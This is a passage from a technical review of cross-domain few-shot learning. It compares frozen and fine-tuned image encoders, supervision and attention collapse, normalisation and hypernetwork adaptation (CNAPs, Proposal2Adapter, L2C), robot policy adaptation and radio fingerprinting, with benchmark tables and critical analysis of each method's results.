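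On X-rays, fine-tuning changed the scores of the same four methods by between −0.3 and +0.5 points. The highest X-ray score in the comparison was 28.9%, from a method that fine-tunes a ResNet-10. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to convolutional networks being better at the local detail in medical images. That may be right, but 28.9% is still a poor score on a 5-way task, where guessing would score about 20%.

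Some of the difficulty may come from errors in the X-ray labels, which a better encoder can't remove. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and the benchmark accepts only one answer per image, even though an image can show several diseases.

A wider range of source data helps somewhat. Guo and colleagues combined layers from several encoders, each trained on a different photograph collection, and chose the combination by cross-validation on the support set. With 50 examples per class, going from two encoders to five raised accuracy from 34.4% to 37.9% on X-rays and from 59.4% to 64.8% on skin lesions. Accuracy on crops and satellite images barely changed, presumably because the first two encoders already had the features needed to classify those images.

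### Supervision collapse

An encoder trained on labels can discard information it does not need to predict them. *CrossTransformers* (Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman, 2020) calls this supervision collapse. ImageNet, for example, puts all commercial aeroplanes in one class. An encoder can therefore map every airliner to nearly the same embedding without increasing its training loss, but those embeddings are useless for telling one model of aircraft from another.

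A prototypical network trained on 712 ImageNet classes scored 46.4% on ImageNet classes it had never seen, where chance was roughly 5%. A classifier with the same architecture, trained on all ImageNet classes including the test classes, scored 84.2% on a matching set of queries when it could choose only among the classes in each task. The images were of the same general kind, so the 38-point gap arose with almost no change of domain.

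However, part of the 38-point gap comes from a shortage of examples. The second classifier was trained on all the labelled images of every class, while the prototypes were computed from a small support set.

Doersch and colleagues also tested the embedding without a classifier. For each of 1,000 images from unseen classes, they found the nine nearest embeddings in a pool with 130 images from every class, seen and unseen. Only 5% of these neighbours came from the right class, which is still far above the roughly 0.1% expected by chance. About two thirds of the images had no neighbour from the right class, and more than half had at least two from the same wrong training class. One image of a screw, for instance, was embedded near buckeyes, the shiny brown seeds of a tree. The embedding had apparently encoded a visual pattern that distinguished one training class and left out the rest of the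 image.

If every episodic training task contrasts similar classes, such as insects with other insects, training does not penalise the encoder for giving a beetle and a car the same embedding. Doersch and colleagues had to retrain their network on tasks that mixed unrelated classes before nearest neighbours in its embedding space were meaningful, even for the training classes.

One of the two remedies they tried, both applied during source training, turns half of the training episodes into tasks in which every image is its own class and the queries are cropped or recoloured copies. The encoder must then keep details that separate images within a class. The share of test images with at least one correct neighbour rose from 34.1% to 48.8%. Prototype accuracy rose from 49.9% to 68.5% on handwritten characters, but only from 52.5% to 53.7% on unseen ImageNet classes. The gains depended on how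 the network normalises its activations at test time. With the other normalisation setting, accuracy on birds fell from 71.7% to 60.9%.

The other remedy, the CrossTransformer, does away with the single embedding per image. The encoder keeps a 14 × 14 grid of vectors, one for each region of the image, and the comparison with class c runs as follows:

1. For each position p in the query, attention finds the regions of the support images of class c that resemble it most.
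2. A weighted average of those regions gives a prototype for that position, t_p.
3. The distance to the class is the mean of ‖t_p − w_p‖² over all positions, where w_p is the query's own vector at p.

The method therefore compares wings with wings and tails with tails. With the weights fixed at test time, accuracy on aircraft models rose from 51.6% with ordinary prototypes to 79.7%, and on handwritten characters from 57.2% to 76.5%. Accuracy on textures rose less, from 69.7% to 76.3%, and some competing methods did better there, probably because a texture has no parts to line up.

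### Attention collapse

A more recent explanation is attention collapse in vision transformers, which include CLIP's image encoder in the 2026 comparison. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, represents each as a vector called a token, and adds one extra token, CLS, whose final value typically serves as the embedding of the whole image. In every layer, the CLS token takes a weighted average over all tokens, including itself, with weights that add up to 1. Attention collapses when nearly all the weight falls on a few tokens, often on CLS itself. If CLS puts 90% of the weight on itself, all the patches together share 10%, and the embedding captures little of the image.

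Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP with LoRA on distant domains spread its attention weights over the image patches. LoRA changes the matrices that produce these weights. MaPLe, which learns extra input tokens and leaves the matrices alone, hardly changed the weights. LoRA averaged 66.0% accuracy and MaPLe 62.8%.

The correlation between wider attention and higher accuracy comes from comparing two methods, and it is loose. On the researchers' measure of attention spread, LoRA's average was less than 1% higher than MaPLe's. On X-rays, MaPLe had the wider spread but the lower accuracy. Before correction, CLIP's attention was also more concentrated for crop images, the easiest collection, than for skin lesions.

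To test whether concentrating attention damages the embedding, Zhao and colleagues added increasingly strong noise to the attention in the last two layers. In the LoRA model, the largest attention weight rose from 0.13 to 0.48. An index of how well the classes separate fell from 6.27 to 3.51, and the match between images and their class descriptions also weakened at every step. The noise therefore damaged the embedding, but it moved attention to the wrong places as well as concentrating it, so it is unclear which change does the harm. They ran the test on miniImageNet, which is close to CLIP's training photographs, and did not report accuracy.

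In another of their experiments, on the four distant collections, they blended the CLS token's attention with noise, a uniform spread over all patches, or the attention computed from the text of the class. Average accuracy was 67.1% without blending, 63.7% with noise, 65.5% with the uniform spread and 67.7% with the text-guided version. Spreading attention evenly should have helped if concentration were the whole problem, so where the attention goes seems to matter more. On X-rays, all four versions scored between 24.6% and 25.3%, so misplaced attention is unlikely to be the main obstacle there, at least for CLIP.

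In *Random Registers for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, Yi, Zou and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer on source photographs with extra learnable tokens in its input, then classified target images by prototypes. The learned tokens lowered accuracy on the target domains, while tokens filled with random noise during training and dropped afterwards raised it. With learned tokens, the network's attention drifted to backgrounds even in the source photographs, which suggests that the tokens had absorbed cues specific to that collection. They argue that the noise forces the network to find weights that still work when something disturbs its attention, and show that the noise-trained network's loss rose less when they perturbed its attention maps.

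### Frozen encoders against trained methods

In segmentation, the evidence favours keeping the model's weights fixed. The task is to mark which pixels of a query image belong to a class, given one or five images in which that class is already marked. The usual score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by the total area they cover together.

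*Training-free Cross-domain Few-shot Segmentation via Robust Semantic Representation and Matching* (Sun, Ren and Zhang, 2026) uses DINOv3, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, and takes no further gradient steps. Across satellite images, skin lesions, chest X-rays and everyday objects, the method averaged 68.4 with one example and 73.1 with five, compared with 65.0 and 70.4 for LoEC, the best trained method.

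LoEC used an older encoder, so Sun and colleagues also tested it with DINOv3. Its one-shot average dropped to 63.4, and its score on X-rays fell from 83.9 to 73.8. Of two other trained methods, one gained 2.6 points with the new encoder and the other lost 0.8. Sun and colleagues attribute these results to overfitting, in which training on a source collection damages general features that the encoder already had. LoEC's drop is consistent with this explanation, since LoEC retrains the encoder itself.

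A strong frozen encoder was not enough by itself, though. Plain prototype matching on DINOv3's final layer averaged only 58.7 with one example, well behind LoEC. Three additions, all without trainable weights, made up the difference:

- Some channels in DINOv3's last layer mostly track position in the image. Rebuilding the features from intermediate layers that carry more meaning raised the average to 62.5.
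- Mixing information from confidently matched parts of the query into the support features raised it to 66.2.
- Comparing the query with several kinds of prototype, from the average of the whole object down to single pixels, raised it to 68.4.

The scores do not follow the order of visual distance. With one example, the method reached 85.4 on X-rays and 82.7 on everyday objects, but 55.7 on skin lesions and 49.7 on satellite images. The X-ray task here is to outline the lungs, which are large and look similar across patients, whereas the task in BSCD-FSL is to name the disease. Chest X-rays differ equally from photographs in both tasks, so distance from photographs alone cannot explain why the first is easy and the second nearly impossible. Performance also depends on whether the encoder has kept the distinction the task requires.

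In *PIKACHU*, Kumar, TehraniNasab and colleagues (2026) classify clinical images with a frozen encoder, using cosine similarity to prototypes of length-normalised embeddings, and learn only the temperature. With PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, accuracy was 0.69 on skin lesions, 0.72 on retinal scans made with light waves (optical coherence tomography) and 0.79 on diabetic eye disease. The method beat zero-shot prediction on all three collections with all four encoders they tried, which supports using a few labelled examples over none. The results give little evidence about whether fine-tuning would have done better. The accuracies are also not comparable with the 5-way scores above, because accuracy depends on the number and balance of the classes.

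### When random prototypes do as well as real ones

A method can improve on plain prototypes for a reason its designers didn't intend. Tao, Won and Choi (2026), in *What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?*, checked for this in a system that recognises objects after a short 3D scan of each. The system scores each object in two ways. The first compares the query's frozen embedding with the object's average image embedding. The second uses a small trained network to convert the query's embedding into 45 numbers, then compares them with a 45-number description of the object's shape, taken from the scan. The system chooses its answer using a weighted sum of the two scores, called the fused score.

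The shape descriptions appeared to help. Tao and colleagues then replaced them with descriptions of random made-up shapes, or gave each object the description of another object's shape, and retrained the small network each time. The table shows accuracy in per cent with DINOv2 as the frozen encoder.

| Objects | Image averages only | Fused, real shapes | Fused, random shapes | Fused, shuffled shapes |
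|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 plain industrial parts (T-LESS) | 56.0 | 59.1 | 58.8 | 58.6 |
| 28 household products (HOPE) | 39.9 | 42.1 | 42.4 | 42.3 |
| 18 gears, nuts and screws | 80.3 | 86.0 | 86.8 | 87.3 |

Nearly all of the improvement remained when the shape descriptions were wrong. With 60 to 160 labelled images of each object, the small network could learn to map an object's images to whatever 45 numbers stood for that object, so the shape description worked as an arbitrary code for the class. An ordinary logistic regression on the same embeddings and labels, without shape descriptions, scored 58.6%, 43.3% and 91.6%.

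Prototypes averaged from support images are still necessary. When Tao and colleagues shuffled the image averages among the classes, accuracy fell to between 1% and 2% on all three collections, below chance, because nothing between the averages and the answer could learn to correct the error. The content of a fixed prototype can also matter when the whole network is trained. In a separate experiment on 100 classes of small photographs, they trained a network from scratch towards prototypes that reflected the meanings of the classes, and it scored 57.1%, compared with 50.0% when they shuffled the same prototypes.

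### Separating the embedding from the classifier

A low few-shot score can mean that the embedding lacks the information, or that the classifier cannot find it with so few examples. Two extra measurements help to tell these apart:

1. Keep the encoder frozen and fit the classifier to many more labelled target examples. If accuracy rises a great deal, the embedding held the information and the small support set was the limit.
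2. Fine-tune the encoder on the same larger set. Any further rise reflects information that the frozen embedding had lost, or held in a form that the classifier could not use.

Guo and colleagues' ResNet-10 results allow a rough version of this, with 50 examples per class as the larger set. The table gives 5-way accuracy in per cent.

| Collection | Frozen, 5 examples | Frozen, 50 examples | Fine-tuned, 50 examples |
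|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | 87.5 | 96.6 | 97.7 |
| Satellite | 75.7 | 86.6 | 90.9 |
| Skin | 43.6 | 57.3 | 66.5 |
| X-ray | 25.4 | 36.0 | 35.5 |

On crops, more examples closed most of the gap and fine-tuning added only 1 point, so the frozen embedding was good enough. On skin lesions, extra examples added 14 points and fine-tuning added another 9, which suggests a weakness in the embedding. On X-rays, extra examples added 11 points and fine-tuning added none, leaving accuracy at only 36%. These results don't show why accuracy stayed so low. The pretrained network may be too poor a starting point for 250 images to fix, or errors in the labels may limit how accurate any model can be. Testing a specialised X-ray encoder or carefully checked labels would help to decide between these explanations.

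Fine-tuning also hinted at where the embedding fails. In all four collections, the first layer changed most relative to its size. That layer responds to simple features such as edges and colours, which a new kind of camera or scanner alters first.

In their fine-tuning experiments, Guo and colleagues compared a linear classifier with class averages on an unchanged embedding. With five examples per class, the averages were more accurate on satellite images (82.2% against 79.1%) and slightly less accurate on skin lesions. With 50 examples, the linear classifier led by 3 points on satellite images and by 5 on skin lesions. They suggest that the averages fell behind because of classes made up of several clusters.

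In experiments by Tao and colleagues, class averages of the frozen embeddings scored 80.3% on the gears, nuts and screws, while a small classifier trained on the same embeddings reached 94.8%. The embeddings contained useful information that averaging lost.

On the household products, by contrast, a better classifier helped little. Class averages scored 39.9%, and logistic regression on the same whole-image embeddings scored only 45.4%. The support images showed each object cut out from its surroundings, but the queries had cluttered backgrounds, which the whole-image embedding mixed with the object. When Tao and colleagues used the objects' known outlines to remove the backgrounds from the queries too, the class averages scored 83.2%.

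Even with backgrounds left in, comparing the encoder's patch vectors instead of its whole-image embedding gave 77.4%. The frozen encoder therefore held enough information to recognise most of the products, and the loss occurred when it condensed the image into one embedding. Testing only classifiers on that embedding would have led to the wrong conclusion that the encoder needed retraining.

The choice of layer can hide information in the same way. In *OT-BLS*, Okamoto, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) segmented images from eight collections with frozen DINOv3, making one prediction from each of the later layers. Always using the last layer gave an average mIoU of 55.7, while using the true answer to pick the best layer for each query gave 65.1. On chest X-rays with one example, the scores were 60.7 and 76.6. Real users don't have the true answer, and picking the best of several predictions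 after the fact inflates the score, so 65.1 is an upper limit. Okamoto and colleagues also chose the layer without the true answer, by checking whether the pixels marked in the query match those marked in the support images. This gave 57.6, about a fifth of the way from 55.7 to the limit.

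## Adjusting the feature extractor from a few examples, without gradients

When a frozen embedding lacks the distinctions a task needs, a method can still change the encoder's computation for each new domain in a forward pass. Some of these methods need no labels, which would suit a hospital with plenty of scans but nobody free to annotate them.

### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each channel of their input and divide by a standard deviation, so that the next layer receives values with mean 0 and variance 1. After training, the network uses means and variances stored from the source data. Images from a new scanner can shift the activations so that the stored values no longer match them, and every later layer then receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

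The simplest remedy is to recompute the statistics on unlabelled target images, as an older method called AdaBN does, which *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) applies to damaged images. A handful of images gives noisy estimates, so Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, blend the source mean μₛ with the target mean μₜ:

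μ = N/(N + n) · μₛ + n/(N + n) · μₜ

They treat the variance the same way. The number of target images is n, and N sets how many images the source statistics count for. With N = 16, a single target image has weight 1/17, and 16 target images together have weight 1/2.

Schneider and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, fog and similar damage. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 rose from 39.2% to 48.6% when the correction used eight unlabelled images at a time, and to 50.7% when it used all 50,000. A network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images gained almost nothing, apparently because its broad pretraining had already supplied what the target statistics would have added. Its error score, measured relative to an older network, fell only from 51.7 to 51.6, and a larger version's score worsened from 45.7 to 47.3.

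For vision transformers, which usually have no batch normalisation, *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the average target embedding from every embedding just before the classifier. Under idealised assumptions, including equally common classes, the source embeddings average to zero, so the target average estimates the shift. With 64 unlabelled images, this raised a transformer's accuracy on the damaged photographs from 55.6% to 59.2%. The correction helps a classifier fitted on source data, but it would not help prototypes computed from target images and compared by Euclidean distance, because subtracting the same vector from every point leaves the distances unchanged.

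### Scaling and shifting each feature

Replacing the statistics of a batch normalisation layer multiplies each channel by one number and adds another. If z is a channel's value under the source statistics, its value under the target statistics is (σₛ/σₜ)z + (μₛ − μₜ)/σₜ. Feature-wise modulation keeps this form but lets a second network choose the two numbers from the support set S:

h′ = γ(S)h + β(S)

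The second network could, for example, set γ close to zero for a colour-sensitive channel when the support images are handwritten characters.

The idea of a network that takes in a whole support set and returns a predictor comes from conditional neural processes, a model family from 2018. These models compute a fixed-length vector ψ(S) from the support set and predict with p(y | x, θ, ψ(S)), where all tasks share the weights θ and ψ(S) is an extra input. Requeima, Gordon and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Flexible Multi-Task Classification Using Conditional Neural Adaptive Processes*, turned ψ(S) into parameters of the image classifier itself. Their system, CNAPs, adapts as follows:

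1. One network encodes every support image and averages the results into a summary, so neither the order nor the number of images matters.
2. Small networks turn this summary, together with the adapted activations of the preceding block, into γ and β for each channel of a frozen ResNet-18. These numbers make up less than 0.7% of the model's parameters.
3. The adapted encoder embeds the support images, and a further network turns the embeddings of each class into that class's weights in a linear classifier.

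The labels matter only in step 3. Simple CNAPS replaces the network in that step with a covariance-aware distance, which reduces the number of trainable parameters by up to 9.2%, according to *Towards Task Sampler Learning for Meta-Learning* (2023).

Requeima and colleagues trained the encoder on 712 ImageNet classes, froze it, and then trained the generating networks on episodes. Training the encoder and the generating networks together diverged in almost every attempt. They suspect that if the encoder can learn all the tasks itself, the generating networks have nothing left to learn.

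The table shows percentage accuracy on five collections that supplied no training episodes. The first two versions of CNAPs learned from episodes from eight image collections, and the third learned only from ImageNet episodes.

| Collection | Encoder not adapted, eight sources | Encoder adapted, eight sources | Encoder adapted, ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 75.9 | 92.1 | 71.4 |
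| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR100) | 48.5 | 53.2 | 45.6 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR10) | 60.0 | 69.9 | 75.6 |
| Traffic signs | 46.2 | 48.4 | 52.4 |
| Everyday objects (MSCOCO) | 36.2 | 39.7 | 42.7 |

Adapting the encoder helped on all five datasets. Using more varied sources raised scores by 21 points on digits and 8 on CIFAR100, but lowered them by 3 to 6 points on the other three. The gain on digits probably comes largely from the handwritten characters of Omniglot, one of the eight sources.

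Requeima and colleagues also learned γ and β by gradient descent on the support set. This took at least five times as long and was less accurate with few examples, but its accuracy caught up with many examples.

### Proposal2Adapter: a weight update from each image

Scaling and shifting can strengthen or mute an encoder's features, but changing its weight matrices can also mix them in new ways. Proposal2Adapter, a hypernetwork by Kamakshidasan and colleagues from November 2026, generates such a change for CLIP's image encoder. The target domain has the same classes as the source domains, for example the same animal species photographed by a new camera. The support images therefore need no labels and only have to show the new conditions.

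For each of n support images, the computation runs as follows:

1. The frozen encoder produces an embedding zᵢ, and a small network C turns it into a code of 128 numbers, cᵢ = C(zᵢ).
2. For each of 24 weight matrices in the encoder's attention layers, two linear decoders turn the code into thin matrices U(cᵢ) and V(cᵢ), each with r = 16 columns. Their product is a proposed update, M(cᵢ) = (α/r) U(cᵢ)V(cᵢ)ᵀ, where α = 32 sets its strength.
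3. The method combines the n images into a single update M̄ and uses W′ = W + M̄ for every query from that domain.

Kamakshidasan and colleagues tried two ways of combining the images. The first averages the updates, M̄ = (1/n) Σ M(cᵢ). The second averages the codes, c̄ = (1/n) Σ cᵢ, and decodes the result once, M̄ = M(c̄).

The results differ because both factors of M depend on the code, so M is quadratic in it. Suppose a code is a single number and M(c) = c²K for some fixed matrix K. Codes of 1 and 3 then give 5K if we average the updates, but 4K if we average the codes. The difference is K times the variance of the codes, which is 1 here. In general, averaging the updates adds a term that depends on how much the support codes vary.

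Averaging 16 updates of rank 16 can also produce a change of rank up to 256, while decoding the average code never gives a rank above 16. In trained models, the averaged update had a rank of about 148, but the 16 strongest directions held 97% of its squared magnitude. The higher rank did not clearly help. On wildlife photographs, averaging the codes scored 1.4 points higher than averaging the updates, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 3.5 across five training runs.

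Each training episode draws 16 support images from one source camera, ignoring their labels, and 16 other images from the same camera as labelled queries. The hypernetwork generates an update from the support images, the updated encoder classifies the queries, and the gradient of the loss changes only the hypernetwork. Because the support and query images are different photographs, the update can lower the loss only by using what the two sets have in common.

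### Domain prompts and stored adapters

Chi, Gu and colleagues (2025) present L2C in *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation*. L2C leaves CLIP's internals unchanged, runs a small side network on the same image and adds the network's output to CLIP's. It gives less weight to whatever resembles CLIP's own output, which encourages the side network to capture information that CLIP lacks.

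To adapt, L2C passes 16 unlabelled target images through the side network together, and an extra token collects the information they share. The token retrieves related entries from a learned store of source-domain knowledge, and the token and entries together form the domain prompt. Attention layers then use the prompt to adjust the image features and the embeddings of the class names. The side network, store and attention layers learn from episodes in the source domains.

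*DA-MergeLoRA* (Reid, Chi and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one LoRA correction for each source domain or cluster of similar domains. A hypernetwork compares the average embedding of the target images with the stored corrections, then mixes the corrections column by column. The mixing weights are positive and add up to 1, so every column of the result is a weighted average of source columns and cannot lie outside their range.

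The table compares the methods on three datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of real domain shifts, using CLIP encoders of the same size. The iWildCam task is to identify the species in photographs from new cameras, scored by macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The FMoW task is to identify the type of land or building in satellite images, scored by accuracy in the region of the world where it is lowest. The PovertyMap task is to estimate wealth from satellite images, scored by the correlation with true wealth in the group where it is lowest.

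| Method | iWildCam | FMoW | PovertyMap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 9.7 | 14.5 | 0.27 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on source domains, no target images | 35.2 | 39.4 | 0.52 |
| L2C | 35.2 | 40.9 | 0.50 |
| DA-MergeLoRA | 33.6 | 52.3 | 0.56 |
| Proposal2Adapter, average of updates | 37.8 | 43.9 | 0.58 |
| Proposal2Adapter, average of codes | 39.2 | 46.5 | 0.56 |

Proposal2Adapter leads on wildlife images and DA-MergeLoRA leads on FMoW. L2C does about as well as a control that Kamakshidasan and colleagues made by fine-tuning CLIP without any target images. The ranking also depends on the encoder. With a larger CLIP, L2C scored 48.6 on iWildCam and Proposal2Adapter scored 44.9. On Camelyon17, a WILDS collection of tissue images from different hospitals, L2C scored 94.2%, while zero-shot CLIP scored 50.1%, no better than guessing.

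L2C's advantage over fine-tuning is clearer on DomainNet, a dataset of 345 kinds of object in six styles, from photographs to quick drawings. Chi and colleagues trained on five styles and tested on the sixth. L2C averaged 61.2% accuracy, against 57.1% for zero-shot CLIP and 44.4% for a CLIP fine-tuned on the source styles, which lost some of its general ability. Quick drawings remained hard for L2C, which scored 17.3% on them, compared with 14.5% for zero-shot CLIP.

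### How much the target images contribute

A gain over zero-shot CLIP combines the effects of training on the source domains and using the support images. Chi and colleagues tested L2C without the domain prompt and the layers that use it, which separates the two effects. This version scored 33.2 on iWildCam and 36.0 on FMoW, so at least four fifths of the improvement over zero-shot CLIP came from source training.

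Reid and colleagues replaced the target images with one learned vector, the same for every domain, and retrained their hypernetwork. The iWildCam score fell from 33.6 to 19.9, but the FMoW score fell only from 52.3 to 52.0, and the score on the tissue images stayed at 96.9. On the last two collections, one fixed mixture of the source corrections therefore worked about as well as mixtures based on the target images.

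Proposal2Adapter depends on its support images. When Kamakshidasan and colleagues generated the update from a different camera's photographs, macro-F1 fell by 22 to 24 points, to about 17. A fixed LoRA correction trained on all the source cameras scored 31.8 on nearly the same test, so using the wrong support set was much worse than using none. The support images may matter because they reveal the camera's habitat, and so which animals to expect.

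With images from the right camera, four were enough to reach 97% of the score achieved with 16. One image was enough to reach 87%, a score of 33 to 34 points, which is slightly below the fine-tuned CLIP that uses no target images.

### Learning from more source domains

For a hypernetwork, each source domain is roughly one training example of how conditions should change the weights. It must extrapolate when the target is unlike all of them, and without labels or a loss at inference, there would be no way to detect a harmful update. Kamakshidasan and colleagues tested part of this by varying the number of source cameras. The table shows macro-F1 on new cameras for the version that averages updates, and how far the score falls when the support images come from the wrong camera.

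| Source cameras | Macro-F1 | Drop with wrong-camera support |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | 26.5 | 11.3 |
| 106 | 30.9 | 16.3 |
| 159 | 35.1 | 20.1 |
| 212 | 37.8 | 21.8 |
| 1,476 | 44.4 | 27.7 |

The score with support images from the wrong camera barely changed, so training on more cameras mainly improved how the hypernetwork uses images from the right one. Adding cameras also added photographs and species. When Kamakshidasan and colleagues chose smaller sets of cameras that still covered every species, going from 53 to 212 cameras added 7 points instead of 11. The last row uses labels that the benchmark normally hides.

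Richer source data also helps models trained without target data. With the larger CLIP, Proposal2Adapter led ordinary fine-tuning on the source data by 3.8 points with 212 cameras, but by only 0.8 points (49.3 against 48.5) with all 1,476. With the smaller CLIP, the lead did not shrink and was still 4 points with all the cameras.

DA-MergeLoRA gained only 2.6 points from the same additional cameras, while the version of Proposal2Adapter in the table gained 6.6. This may be because DA-MergeLoRA only averages stored corrections, but the two training procedures differed too much to isolate the cause.

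All the test cameras were wildlife cameras, so these results are weak evidence about other kinds of target. Kamakshidasan and colleagues ran a harder test on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They trained the hypernetwork on 30 tasks from three groups and tested it on ten tasks from a fourth, giving it images from one demonstration of each new task. When the held-out tasks concerned spatial arrangement, the adapted policy succeeded 17.9% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a fixed LoRA correction and zero for the unadapted policy. On held-out long tasks, it succeeded 0.3% of the time. Further training on 120 tasks instead of 30 raised success from 9.2% to 16.7% on one group and from 0.1% to 4.0% on the long tasks, but hardly changed it on the other two.

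### What one demonstration teaches a robot

A demonstration shows both a task and an environment, and an adaptation method may learn about either. In one LIBERO task, the robot had to put a book in the back compartment of a desk caddy. With an update generated from a demonstration of that task, it succeeded in 69 of 150 attempts. It succeeded equally often when the update came from a demonstration of the same book going into the left compartment. The update seems to have carried information about the scene and how to handle the book, with the goal coming from the written instruction.

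Fine-tuning on a demonstration had nearly the opposite effect in *Domain Arithmetic* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2026). They started with π0.5, a pretrained policy that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, already trained on 40 simulated tasks. They then moved the camera and fine-tuned the policy on one demonstration from each of five scenes. The table gives the success rate over all 40 tasks, in per cent, for three sizes of camera shift.

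| Policy | Small shift | Medium shift | Large shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not adapted | 88.3 | 63.9 | 11.3 |
| Fine-tuned on the demonstrations | 43.4 | 33.3 | 17.8 |
| Domain arithmetic | 92.0 | 80.8 | 64.4 |

The fine-tuned policy did well on the demonstrated tasks but failed on most others that it could do before fine-tuning. Kang and colleagues compared the weight changes from different fine-tuning runs. Changes learned from the same task under different cameras were very similar. Changes learned from different tasks overlapped only a little more when the camera was the same than when it differed. When trained on one task, the policy could lower the loss by memorising that task, with no incentive to learn the camera separately. In the wildlife episodes of Proposal2Adapter, by contrast, the query photographs differ from the support photographs, which penalises memorising the examples.

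In domain arithmetic, Kang and colleagues fine-tune one copy of the policy on a demonstration under the new camera and a second copy on a demonstration of the same task under the old camera. They subtract the second copy's weight change from the first's to remove the effect of the task, filter out noise, and add 0.8 times the remainder to the original weights. The method still uses gradients, since each copy needs 1,000 training steps.

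Domain arithmetic was also tested on a physical robot arm with a moved camera, using a single demonstration of stacking a cube. Across 60 attempts at five tasks, the unadapted policy succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 52% after ordinary fine-tuning and 82% with domain arithmetic.

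## Recognising new radio devices, and examples that no longer match conditions

Radio fingerprinting identifies a transmitter from small flaws in its signal. No two oscillators or power amplifiers are exactly alike, so two devices of the same model produce slightly different waveforms even when they send the same message. The fingerprint helps detect impostors because a device can fake the address in its messages but cannot easily change its analogue hardware.

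Walls, distance and the receiver also alter the waveform, usually far more than the flaws do, so a network can learn the surroundings along with the device. *ADL-ID* (2023) reports that accuracy fell from around 90% to 20% when a network trained on one day's recordings was tested on signals from the following three days. This happened with both WiFi and LoRa, a long-range protocol for low-power devices. In *Towards Receiver-Agnostic and Collaborative Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2022), a network did well only on signals from the receiver that supplied its training data, or from a receiver with very similar hardware. On the worst of 20 receivers, its accuracy was 20%.

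Researchers mostly blamed these failures on the radio channel, the path the signal takes through the air. AlHazbi, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (2023), in *The Day-After-Tomorrow*, found another cause by connecting transmitters to a receiver with a cable. Accuracy was about 1 if the radios stayed on between the training and test recordings, but about 0.5 if someone switched them off and on again, so part of the shift comes from the hardware itself. In wireless tests, converting the raw samples into images before classification raised accuracy from about 0.45 to 0.85.

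### GPT-2 as a signal encoder

The radio study by Zhao and colleagues shows how far a few labelled signals can repair such failures. Their system handles a signal in four steps:

1. A two-layer convolutional network converts 256 samples of the radio wave into 64 vectors of 768 numbers, the format in which GPT-2 receives text.
2. GPT-2 turns this sequence into a single vector of 768 numbers. Its attention and feed-forward layers keep the weights they learned from text, and training on radio signals changes only its position embeddings and normalisation layers.
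3. A small network compares the signal with 13 short learned waveforms, called shapelets, and converts the 13 match scores into 64 more numbers.
4. The two vectors together form the embedding. If labelled examples are available, the system uses a prototype classifier. Otherwise, it uses a linear classifier trained on the source signals.

Zhao and colleagues trained the system without episodes, using an ordinary classification loss plus penalties that keep the shapelets distinct. They tested it on six collections of signals, holding back some distances, days or locations as target domains. The source and target domains contained the same devices. They repeated each test 30 times, with 30 queries per device.

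The table gives accuracy in per cent on the target domains of five collections. In each pair, the first number is for the GPT-2 system and the second for RF-PTN, an earlier prototypical network for radio signals. Zhao and colleagues ran RF-PTN without its usual retraining on target examples.

| Collection | Devices | What changed | Chance | Zero-shot | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
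| ORACLE (WiFi) | 16 | distance | 6.3 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 73.8 / 65.8 | 84.0 / 69.8 |
| CORES (WiFi) | 58 | day | 1.7 | 87.9 / 77.1 | 97.7 / 97.4 | 99.5 / 98.4 |
| WiSig (WiFi) | 130 | day | 0.8 | 75.9 / 65.2 | 83.6 / 86.2 | 91.0 / 91.7 |
| BLE (Bluetooth) | 9 | location | 11.1 | 79.5 / 75.4 | 82.1 / 80.4 | 85.1 / 83.7 |
| NetSTAR (LoRa) | 25 | day | 4.0 | 23.6 / 19.4 | 26.6 / 28.2 | 41.2 / 43.2 |

One labelled signal per device added 56 points on ORACLE but only 3 on NetSTAR. The older RF-PTN was slightly better on WiSig and NetSTAR, with one example and with five. The sixth collection has ten LoRa transmitters and a target location without line of sight. Zero-shot accuracy there was 20%, twice chance.

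Zhao and colleagues credit the gain on ORACLE to language models' in-context learning, although GPT-2 never processes an example and a query together. RF-PTN, which contains no language model, gained 58 points on ORACLE from one example, so the prototypes can explain the improvement. BERT, RoBERTa and the much larger LLaMA performed about as well as GPT-2, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the size of the language model was not the main limit.

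They also tested the system on new devices by training it on one collection and testing it on another. Accuracy was generally higher when both collections used the same protocol. In the best case, a system trained on LoRa signals identified the nine Bluetooth devices with about 85% accuracy from five examples each. That matches the average for the system trained on Bluetooth signals, though comparing a best case with an average makes the transfer look better than it is.

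### Why one example was enough on ORACLE

The change of distance in ORACLE may have moved each device's cluster of embeddings without mixing it with the others, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this. The old classifier's boundaries would then have been in the wrong places, but one example per device would have been enough to locate the moved clusters. The RF-PTN results fit this account. Its zero-shot accuracy was close to chance, yet one example raised it to 66%, so its encoder must still have separated many of the devices.

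On NetSTAR, the new day may have made the devices' clusters overlap, in which case a single signal is a poor guide to where its device's embeddings lie. Going from one example to five added 15 points, which suggests that the clusters were still partly separate and that averaging made the separation easier to find. Fitting a classifier to many more labelled NetSTAR signals would show how much separation remained.

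The ORACLE scores may also be too optimistic. With five examples, accuracy was 84% in the new conditions, compared with 71% in the source conditions. This may be because the prototypes only have to work at one distance, while the trained classifier has to cover several. However, the examples and queries came from the same conditions, so they may also have shared recording traits unrelated to the transmitter. Taking the examples from one recording session and the queries from another would remove that advantage.

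### Shifting only the query

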